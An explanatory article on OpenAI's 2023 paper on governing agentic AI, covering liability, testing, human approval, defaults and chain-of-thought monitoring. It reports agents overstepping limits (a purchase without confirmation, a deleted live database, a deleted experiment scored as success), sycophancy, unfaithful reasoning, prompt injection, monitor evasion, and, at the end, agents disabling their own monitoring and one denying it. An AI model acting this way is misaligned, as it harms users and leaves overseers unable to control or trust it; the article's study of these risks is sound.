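# The safety practices for AI agents in OpenAI's 2023 paper

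## What the paper proposes and who it holds responsible

AI agents are software that carries out tasks for people by taking actions such as searching the web, writing and running code, sending messages and buying things. Most run on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Agents work with little supervision, so a mistake can cost money or do damage before anyone notices, and it may be hard to say who should be held responsible.

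In December 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal, Miles Brundage and thirteen colleagues. It proposes seven practices for keeping AI agents safe and lists unsolved questions under each. The paper offers these practices to help society agree on the precautions that anyone who builds, runs or uses an agent should take.

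### What counts as an agent

Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and other AI systems, so they used the term "agenticness" for how far a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They split agenticness into four components.

Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than one that can only sort texts into those two subjects. Environmental complexity increases with the number of domains, people and tools involved and with the time the work takes. A program that plays every board game expertly can handle a more complex environment than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system handles the unexpected. The authors rank human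 customer-service staff above automated systems that follow fixed rules. Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goal with little human help. A car with "level 3" autonomy, which drives itself under certain conditions, operates more independently than a car whose driver must steer throughout.

None of this depends on consciousness or a human-like manner, and the authors generally assume that people set the agent's goals. The systems of the time were weak. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, an April 2024 talk to OpenAI's public forum, Shavit described an agent told to optimize its own code. It started a second agent with the same instruction, which started another, and no work got done. A year later, the legal scholar Noam Kolt noted in AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) that companies were offering agents that order groceries and book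 flights, but still called them unreliable.

### Three parties and a plane ticket

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three main parties, using the example of an app that schedules meetings. The model developer trains the AI model inside the agent, which in the example is OpenAI's GPT-4. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, including its tools and interface. OpenAI and an app company share this role in the example. OpenAI hosts the model and connects it to tools through its Assistants API, a service for programmers, while the app company designs the interface, writes the model's standing instructions and supplies the email template for invitations. The user is the customer who opens a session and gives the assistant its scheduling requirements. Anyone else the agent deals with, such as the people it invites, is a third party.

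The roles easily overlap. If the app company trains GPT-4 further on its own data, it may take on part of the model developer's role too. The authors consider it important to work out how several companies should divide the duties of a single role, but leave that question outside the paper's scope.

The paper's main example of harm is small. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, so that it did not misread the request. The system deployer could have required the user's explicit approval before the agent acted. The user could have refused to let a system with a known record of errors spend money. Even the airline could have required a human's consent to the purchase.

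Each of the four parties can therefore blame the other three. Shavit retold the story in the 2024 talk, with a California roll and a $2,000 ticket, and concluded that "maybe nobody in particular feels like it was on them". If so, nobody fixes the fault, and the next customer also gets a ticket to Japan. The paper also warns that the blame can fall on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

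Companies have already tried to blame their AI systems for mistakes. Shavit cited Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount. The airline lost after arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own answer.

### The argument for an agreed baseline

Shavit and colleagues start from the economics of tort law, the body of law under which people claim compensation for harm. On this view, holding someone responsible for a harm is meant to give people a reason to prevent such harms as efficiently as possible. This works only if someone is held responsible, so they argue that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The term covers a person, a company or another legal body, but never an AI system alone.

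To determine which party is responsible for a harm, society must already have agreed on what the paper calls baseline best practices, the precautions that a prudent developer, deployer or user takes. One can then compare each party's actions with the baseline and identify which departure from it allowed the harm. Knowing this in advance gives each party a reason to take its precautions. Suppose the baseline required deployers to get the user's consent before any large purchase. The deployer would be responsible if the cheesecake agent bought the ticket without asking, but the user would be responsible if the agent showed the fare and destination and the user approved the purchase.

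A baseline of this kind is looser than the legal "standard of care", the level of caution below which a party becomes liable for the harm that follows. The authors want courts to draw on it when they have to set that standard. Legislators could also make some of the practices compulsory, and companies could write them into terms of use or into insurance policies whose terms depend on which practices the buyer agrees to follow. Shavit hoped for some help from the market too, since an agent that bungles its tasks annoys its own users, and suggested "a Yelp for agents".

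For all of these uses, everyone must know what the baseline requires, and outsiders must be able to tell whether a party followed it. The second condition was far from met in early 2025. AI Frontiers reported that, in a public index of 67 agents that Kolt had helped compile, fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported safety evaluations by outsiders.

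### Rival answers

Shavit and colleagues assume that somebody must answer for every uncompensated harm, and they use the baseline to identify who fell short. They give no rule for assigning responsibility when every party keeps to the baseline and the agent still does harm.

Some of the proposals the paper cites would fill the gap. One is to make agents legal persons, as companies are, and require insurance for them, so that the victim has someone to claim from even when no human was careless. Another is to regulate particular kinds of AI. Three of the paper's authors, Shavit, Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe, had co-written such a proposal for the most capable models earlier in 2023. The authors reply that all these schemes address the same incentive problem, and that solving it requires an agreed baseline. This is partly right for insurance, because an insurer needs some idea of which precautions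 lower the risk before it can set a premium. But an insurer can pay a victim without proving that anyone fell short of the baseline.

The law professor Gabriel Weil finds the same gap in negligence law, under which a party pays only if it was careless. He is not writing about the OpenAI paper, but his objection also applies to it. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he explains that AI developers are currently liable only if they skipped well-established precautions that would provably have prevented the injury. If OpenAI ran all the standard tests on a new model, and a criminal then got around its safeguards and used it for a huge internet scam, OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. A list of baseline practices can therefore leave a company with no financial reason to do more than the list requires.

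In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a talk for the Berkman Klein Center, Weil instead proposes strict liability, which makes a party pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Weil would add compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) lends this some support, drawing on economic research in which developers tend to be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The people who operate a system can do less to prevent harm as it grows more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than they do. This is a reason against the even spread of blame in the plane-ticket story, because users do less as systems become more agentic. The same research also raises the concern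 that strict liability could slow the adoption of safer technology or chill innovation, but leaves open how serious that would be.

The two approaches can coexist. A baseline suits cases where a user gives a credit card to an untested agent, while strict liability covers harm that occurs even when everyone has been careful. The premise that somebody should answer for every uncompensated harm is closer to Weil's position than to a baseline alone.

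O'Keefe has since gone further, in *Law-Following AI*, where O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) doubt that any penalty after the fact is enough when the stakes are high. An agent's lawbreaking may be hard to detect and its causal role hard to prove, a company may be unable to pay, and legal immunities often protect governments from being sued. They propose that the law place duties on the agents themselves and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. An agent would have to pass a test before deployment in any government post where its lawbreaking could threaten life or liberty. They are much less sure what to require of private companies in advance, and they offer the scheme as a complement to liability. The scheme would not make agents legal persons, and O'Keefe (2025) expressly declines to argue for that step in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*

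### Who owes which duty

The most obvious complaint about the 2023 paper is that it doesn't fully assign responsibility. A baseline can show who fell short only if it assigns each precaution to a specific party, but Shavit and colleagues often write that "system deployers or users" should do something, or ask in their open questions whose job it is.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" deliberately leaves open how responsibility should be divided, saying that the right division depends on the setting. If a hospital uses an agent to diagnose patients, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor, who is the user. If a company sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, more should perhaps fall on the company. The paper adds that the field was too young for strong recommendations, and that AI developers neither can nor should settle such questions alone.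 The last point has some force, since OpenAI both develops models and deploys systems, and an allocation by its own staff would have looked self-serving.

But the hospital example supports allocating responsibility differently in each setting, not leaving it unallocated. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article by Kolt, offers a general test that the OpenAI paper lacks. It places liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and resources to repair it. A court or legislator would ask who had seen the safety tests, who could change the agent's design, and who had the money. The test also avoids a bad incentive. If liability simply depended on control, as it tends to when one person acts on another's behalf, a company could escape it by controlling its agents less.

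*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) recommends that developers spell out each party's role and learn from the norms that govern financial advisers and attorneys. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, in Solicitors Journal, likewise argues that the parties should divide responsibility explicitly in advance, so that courts need not work it out later. No general agreement has followed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is still uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with AI, partly because responsibility is spread over so many parties. The incentive that Shavit and colleagues want to create will remain weak until somebody settles how responsibility is divided, at least for common cases such as purchases.

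### The seven practices and what they leave out

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommends testing whether an agent suits its task, limiting its actions and requiring human approval for the riskiest, giving it cautious default behavior, showing the user what it does and why, having a second AI system monitor it, making it traceable to an accountable person, and keeping the ability to stop it. The paper recommends using these practices together, so that one can catch what another misses.

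The authors also say that their list doesn't cover how to secure agents against attackers who hijack them, though they expected this to be a significant challenge. In the talk, Shavit named prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The list also leaves out how to train a capable model that follows its user's goals, because the methods were changing fast and nobody could reliably predict a model's behavior from how it was trained. That puts a good part of the model developer's work outside the baseline, which is awkward if developers are often the ones who can prevent harm most cheaply. The authors state that the seven practices together would not fully control the risks of the AI systems of 2023, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones.

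*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* also lists four indirect effects of AI agents that need different remedies from the harm a single agent can do: races to adopt agents before they are reliable, worker displacement and uneven access to the benefits, shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders, and failures that affect many similar agents at once.

OpenAI launched a grant program with the paper to get outside help with the open questions. Under OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), applicants could request $10,000 to $100,000 for projects lasting three to eight months. Applications opened on December 14, 2023 and closed on January 20, 2024. The areas of interest covered each of the seven practices and the indirect effects of agents, and OpenAI preferred work that could influence the development of agents within about a year. Shavit said in April 2024 that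 the company had "allocated a whole bunch of large grants" and that results were still to come. OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the recipients or their findings.

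## Testing an agent, limiting its actions and setting its defaults

### Testing whether an agent suits its task

Shavit and colleagues want the system deployer or the user to check that an agent can do a job reliably before anyone depends on it. When little is at stake, they accept a less reliable agent as long as the interface makes clear what to expect.

A deployer can test an agent on each part of its job separately. An early deployer of GPT-4 was building an agent to troubleshoot problems on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. The deployer divided the work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote separate tests for each. A deployer that cannot list every subtask can start by testing the riskiest actions, such as payments.

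An agent that does well on each step of a long task can still fail the task, because small error rates compound. For example (this calculation is not in the 2023 paper), if every step must go right and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes N steps with probability p^N. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time.

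The result changes a great deal if the agent corrects its own errors. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one that makes an error on 0.1% of steps and repairs none. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use illustrative numbers to model a slower kind of failure. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step after that has a 5% chance of turning the error into irreversible failure. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers, and about 60% do if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

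In practice, agents often fail to recover from mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, so errors are not independent. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs without errors but makes the others harder to recover.

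Agents' recovery from mistakes depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Coding agents often missed their mistakes but recovered because they got plenty of feedback, while agents operating computers noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also finds that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably help. Giving an agent something to check its work against will therefore probably help more than telling it to be careful.

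Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than also testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Even these tests can mislead a tester who looks only at the final result. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

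A single successful run doesn't show much either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for customer service and one for general assistance. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Over the 24 months of model releases to mid-2026, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

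Deployers can also use repeated runs to spot likely errors when they don't know the right answers. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers 1,140 runs of six models. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time when they were most consistent in which tools they used and in what order, and 61.2% of the time when they were least consistent.

The paper raises the question of how much testing is sufficient, but nobody has set a general threshold. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that more autonomous agents should have to be more reliable, and that organizations should set minimum scores before moving an agent from a trial to real use. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

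Shavit and colleagues also ask how to test an agent and its user together, since some failures emerge only when the two interact. A user may miss errors that a test of the agent alone would expose. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects. Shavit and colleagues also ask which failures no test can be expected to find in advance. They suggest relying more on other precautions, such as human approval, while testing remains immature.

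Shavit and colleagues leave three more questions open. They ask which tests the model developer should run, and suggest checks that are useful in every setting, such as whether the model tends to follow its user's goals. They ask how a deployer should tell users where an agent is reliable, and when a user who ignores that information becomes responsible for the harm. They also ask which dangerous capabilities companies should have to test for, both in specific industries and in agents generally. Their examples include generating personalized propaganda and assisting cyberattacks.

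### Limiting what an agent can do

Shavit and colleagues want an agent to get the user's explicit approval for actions where even a small chance of error is too much, such as a large payment that nobody can reverse. They would ban other actions outright, possibly including the control of weapons. They also propose periodic time-outs, when an agent stops until a person has reviewed its work and authorized it to continue. All these limits make the agent less useful. The model developer can build them into the model, the deployer can put them in the surrounding software, and the user can add more.

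Frequent stops also limit how far errors can compound. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time.

A capable agent may find a way around a ban. In the paper's example, an agent that is allowed to send email uses it to persuade someone else to take the forbidden action. Shavit and colleagues suggest routing an agent's contact with the outside world through monitored channels and running it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the software inside can reach. They doubt that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents, and they leave open how to improve sandboxes and how to test them without risking an escape.

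"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" also asks how a deployer can test whether an agent obeys its limits. Rabanser and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required user confirmation, and how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Software that withholds the payment details or the database password is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to the model.

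A limit on an agent's actions may not prevent unwanted changes, even when the agent obeys it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the workspace they had permission to use but did more than anyone had asked. For example, an agent with permission to edit a folder can rewrite every file in it when the user wanted one line changed.

### Whether human approval protects

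Shavit and colleagues feared that users' approval of an agent's actions could become a "rubber stamp". Users need enough context to understand what they are approving, and the more requests they get, the less time they can spend on each. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some evidence from 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do to the files.

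Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a second AI system would check actions instead, by default on most individual and team plans. This system blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

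To compare the two methods, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

People refused 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People's refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone, so human review added almost nothing in this setting.

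The study has limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify the new default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own work at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may choose differently for different kinds of work.

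The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that the practice it replaces is rarely careful review. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Requiring approval for every action can therefore lead users to turn approval off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Users also interrupted it more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require human approval of every action, and should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene.

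The automated check still makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the check missed 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, covers tidying a proposed code change but not overwriting the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

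In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that automated checks are better than constant approval requests. He is more worried about the 11% of dangerous commands that got through, and about prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent. A firm hired by Anthropic made 720 such attacks on Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. None succeeded, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running a test. The download tool steals the user's data, and Willison cannot see how any automated check would catch it.

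Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. This works even when every check fails. For example, an agent with a $50 spending limit cannot buy a $2,000 plane ticket, whoever approves it. But many useful jobs need dangerous access, and Anthropic notes that sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs its own configuration. Willison says he is still working out this approach.

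The Anthropic study doesn't refute Shavit and colleagues, who proposed requiring approval for a few important decisions rather than every command. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model in which a reviewer can read five requests a day carefully but, given five hundred, tires and starts approving everything. The February data suggest that limiting approval in this way is feasible. Claude estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's service for programmers were irreversible. If only those actions needed approval, an agent taking 500 actions would need it for about four.

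Anthropic also found that users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This gives some support to selective approval, since people evidently engage with decisions they can understand. But most actions are safe and deserve approval, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rates don't show how many dangerous plans people catch. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it.

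Testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is a more serious problem for the paper because fatigue cannot explain mistakes made before people had seen many requests. Asking less often will not be enough unless the requests are also easier to judge. A fare and a destination are much easier to judge than a line of code, so approval probably protects better against the unwanted plane ticket than against a destructive command. None of these studies tests the rare, well-explained requests with real stakes that the paper recommends.

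The remaining open questions are mostly about making approval work:

- **Which actions need it?** Shavit and colleagues ask how the answer should depend on an agent's record at the task, and whether some acts, such as signing a contract, should always require it.
- **What should the user see?** *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating what the user wanted, showing the exact action and its combined effect with earlier ones, and making every claim checkable.
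- **How can reviewers avoid rubber-stamping?** The paper suggests minimum review times. A forced wait gives people time to read a request, but it doesn't make them read it.
- **How can anyone measure whether oversight is meaningful?** Anthropic's method of planting a harmless copy of a dangerous request is a good start, and other deployers could use it on their own reviewers.

### What an agent does without instructions

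Approval requests are less necessary if the agent rarely attempts anything drastic. Shavit and colleagues want model developers to give agents sensible default behavior, because users don't want to list every preference when they ask for help with something like baking a cake. An agent could assume by default that users prefer not to spend money, and choose the least disruptive way of reaching the goal. Users should usually be able to override these defaults, though the paper says it may be important for agents to refuse to carry out harm that a user intends.

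An agent should also ask when it is unsure what the user wants, especially if the answer would change what it does. But asking too often makes the agent tiresome to use, and questions about sensitive preferences can intrude on privacy. An agent that knows the user better doesn't necessarily behave better, since some AI systems tell people what they seem to want to hear.

Claude Code already asks users questions fairly often. In Anthropic's February data, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time, clarifying a vague request 13% of the time, and seeking approval 11% of the time. Asking more on harder tasks is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

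OpenAI has since written much more detailed defaults. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent to agree with the user on a "scope of autonomy". This covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask, and sets a time limit after which the agent needs fresh confirmation. In one example, the agent proposes a $4,000 budget for a business trip and waits for the user to agree before booking. The *Model Spec* also warns that asking for too many trivial confirmations could teach users to approve everything.

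Within that scope, the agent should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. If asked to delete old promotional emails, it should suggest archiving them instead. These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update and list no changes to these rules, though they mention some small unspecified edits. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully follow the document.

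The *Model Spec* helps answer the paper's open questions about defaults. One is what other defaults would reduce harm, and OpenAI adds making backups before irreversible steps and trying a dry run first. Another is what should happen when defaults conflict. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority and tells the model to do nothing if two of the highest-ranking ones conflict. Doing nothing is usually cautious, but it can also cause harm if the agent is halfway through a task.

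The last question is how to divide responsibility for defaults between the model developer and the system deployer, particularly when the developer never meant its model to power that agent. OpenAI gives its rules on scope and side effects the highest rank, so companies that build on its models cannot switch them off. This makes OpenAI responsible for building those defaults into its models. The deployer still chooses the agent's tools and can set its budget. An agent built on another company's model may have no such rules.

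## Showing and monitoring what an agent does

### What the user can see

Users can only stop an agent's mistake if they notice it. Shavit and colleagues therefore want system deployers to show users the chain of thought (the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers or acts) and an action ledger (a record of what the agent has done).

An agent's chain of thought helps a user see why it is about to act, including when it is pursuing the wrong goal. It also helps programmers trace a fault afterwards. Deployers could also show everything the agent receives from tools and other agents, so the user can spot an outsider trying to manipulate the agent.

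The ledger doesn't interrupt anyone, so it can cover far more actions than human approval can. But users learn about an action from the ledger only after it has happened, when they can only try to undo it. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" therefore argues that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. For example, an agent can add a calendar entry and record it in the ledger, but it should get the user's consent before buying a nonrefundable plane ticket.

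Shavit and colleagues had four doubts about showing users an agent's reasoning. Early research had found that models sometimes don't rely on the reasoning they write, so showing it could give users false confidence. The reasoning may run to thousands of words per action, more than anyone can keep up with. Shavit said in the 2024 talk that users would then need a summary, which might hide something important. Future systems may perform better if they reason in compressed forms that people cannot read. An agent that has to explain its actions afterwards is also likely to make up its reasons.

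### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Researchers often test the first doubt with hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering mention such cues significantly more often than older models, but still leave out a lot. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites tests by Anthropic in which reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint only 25% of the time. The rates depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one AI judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a method based partly on matching text patterns gave 82.6%.

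In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 study from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues say that for most practical purposes, a model's reasoning only has to let a monitor predict something specific about the model's behavior, such as whether it cheated. They call this monitorability. They argue that faithfulness is the wrong test for these purposes because it requires reasoning to reflect everything that happens inside the model. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, since one that cannot read French cannot use reasoning written in French, however honest it is.

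The monitorability score is the share of true cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, one that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Hints complicate a monitor's score because the model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer, D, 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers. A monitor gets the maximum score for catching cases if it flags at least that share of the D answers.

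Guan and colleagues ran 13 evaluations of this general kind. Some used hints, others used mathematics problems with few possible solutions, and others used impossible programming tasks that a model could "pass" only by cheating. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors scored very low on a test of whether they could tell when a model was agreeing with a user to please them. *Lie to Me* found that models were less open about hints involving social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. Users who read an agent's reasoning may therefore miss cases where it is telling them what they want to hear.

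The overall results in late 2025 were still fairly good. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also scored several leading models highly on whether a person could follow their reasoning and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, had already called readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity".

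OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was also more often empty or nearly empty. The gap with the previous model narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length. It persisted in one test where the model had to suggest a diagnosis and OpenAI sometimes added the patient's own opinion to the case. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent medical grounds for them.

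The cause is disputed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says safety experts are alarmed by "recurrent depth", a design that saves computing power but leaves part of the model's reasoning unexpressed. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, instead blames the models' growing intelligence. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. If Korbak is right, the problem will probably get worse whatever design companies choose. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

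### Whether to require readable reasoning

Shavit and colleagues ask whether deployers should have to show users an agent's reasoning. The best argument for requiring this is that final answers leave out a lot. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, models mentioned a hint in 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches, but the gap is large. Guan and colleagues noted that Anthropic and Google gave programmers only summaries of the reasoning from Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.5 and 3, not the full text.

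The main argument against the requirement is that it could make the reasoning less honest. OpenAI says it treats the chain of thought as a private space during training, where a model isn't punished for what it writes. If every customer read that text, companies would have a reason to train models to make it look good. Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The reasoning became much shorter, and some of it was eventually just single filler words such as "Weasel". In a narrower experiment, they penalized the model for mentioning three topics, and monitorability fell slightly in only one of 13 evaluations.

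A better rule might require deployers to keep the agent's reasoning and make it available to a monitor, or to an investigator if harm occurs. Companies would then be under less pressure to polish the reasoning, though users would have to trust someone else to read it.

The authors also ask whether all reasoning, including messages between agents, should have to be in natural language so that people can audit it. This requirement makes sense for messages between agents, which a deployer can record. It is less useful for a model's own reasoning, because a model can comply by writing very little, as Astra often does. It could also rule out harmless model designs. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that drafts text in blocks and found it about as monitorable as a conventional model from the same family, possibly because it still works through the blocks in order.

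Requiring a minimum monitorability score would be more direct. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are safe, but Gizmodo notes that the company did not define the limit.

The paper also raises the question of how developers can make written reasoning more faithful and easier to read. One option is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that this can match a larger model run at low reasoning effort and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power and may slightly reduce capability. Training can help too, although *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that the gains depend strongly on the training data.

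Another option is to ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it used the hint. OpenAI found that this helped monitors, mainly because of the new reasoning that the model wrote before replying. The replies alone helped less, which partly confirms the paper's doubt about agents that explain themselves afterwards. But the result also suggests that asking is worthwhile if the monitor reads the reasoning as well as the reply.

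The last two questions are how deployers can make the agent's reasoning easy to understand and act on, and how users can find the few actions most likely to be wrong. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, suggest showing users the consequential steps and the current state of the task, and keeping the detailed record for developers. This gives users fewer steps to review but doesn't show them which ones are wrong.

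### A second AI system as monitor

In automatic monitoring, a second AI system reads the agent's reasoning and actions and checks them against what the user wanted. The deployer can provide the monitor as a service, or users can set up their own. It works faster and more cheaply than a human reviewer, and it may catch things a person cannot see, such as hidden messages in images. Shavit called automatic monitoring the most promising of the seven practices.

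Monitoring still costs money. A monitor the same size as the agent can double the computing bill if it reads everything the agent writes, and the bill rises further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss what a more capable agent does. Shavit and colleagues hoped that recognizing bad behavior would be easier than producing good behavior, and Guan and colleagues offer some support for this. Weak monitors improved when they had more time to reason, and improved faster when they could read the agent's chain of thought. Cheap monitoring therefore depends partly on readable reasoning, which makes the decline in Astra more worrying.

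The authors also feared that deployers would reduce monitoring to undercut each other on price. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". When the model developer does the monitoring, deployers cannot save money by dropping it.

But this also lets one company see a great deal of private activity. Shavit and colleagues warn that stored records create privacy risks, that people may censor themselves when they know they are being monitored, and that authoritarian governments could use the same systems for control. Running the monitor on the user's own computer would avoid some of these problems, at the user's expense.

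Another problem is that a prompt injection that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor that reads the same text, and then nobody reports the attack. When an audience member at the 2024 talk suggested using another company's AI as the monitor, Shavit welcomed the idea. A different model should help, because similar models tend to fail in similar ways. But Shi and DiFranzo point out that it can still be wrong if it relies on the same incomplete record. Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which text in a model's final response had fooled their monitors, and they suggest combining monitors that see different parts of an agent's work.

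A monitor also has to stay on. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

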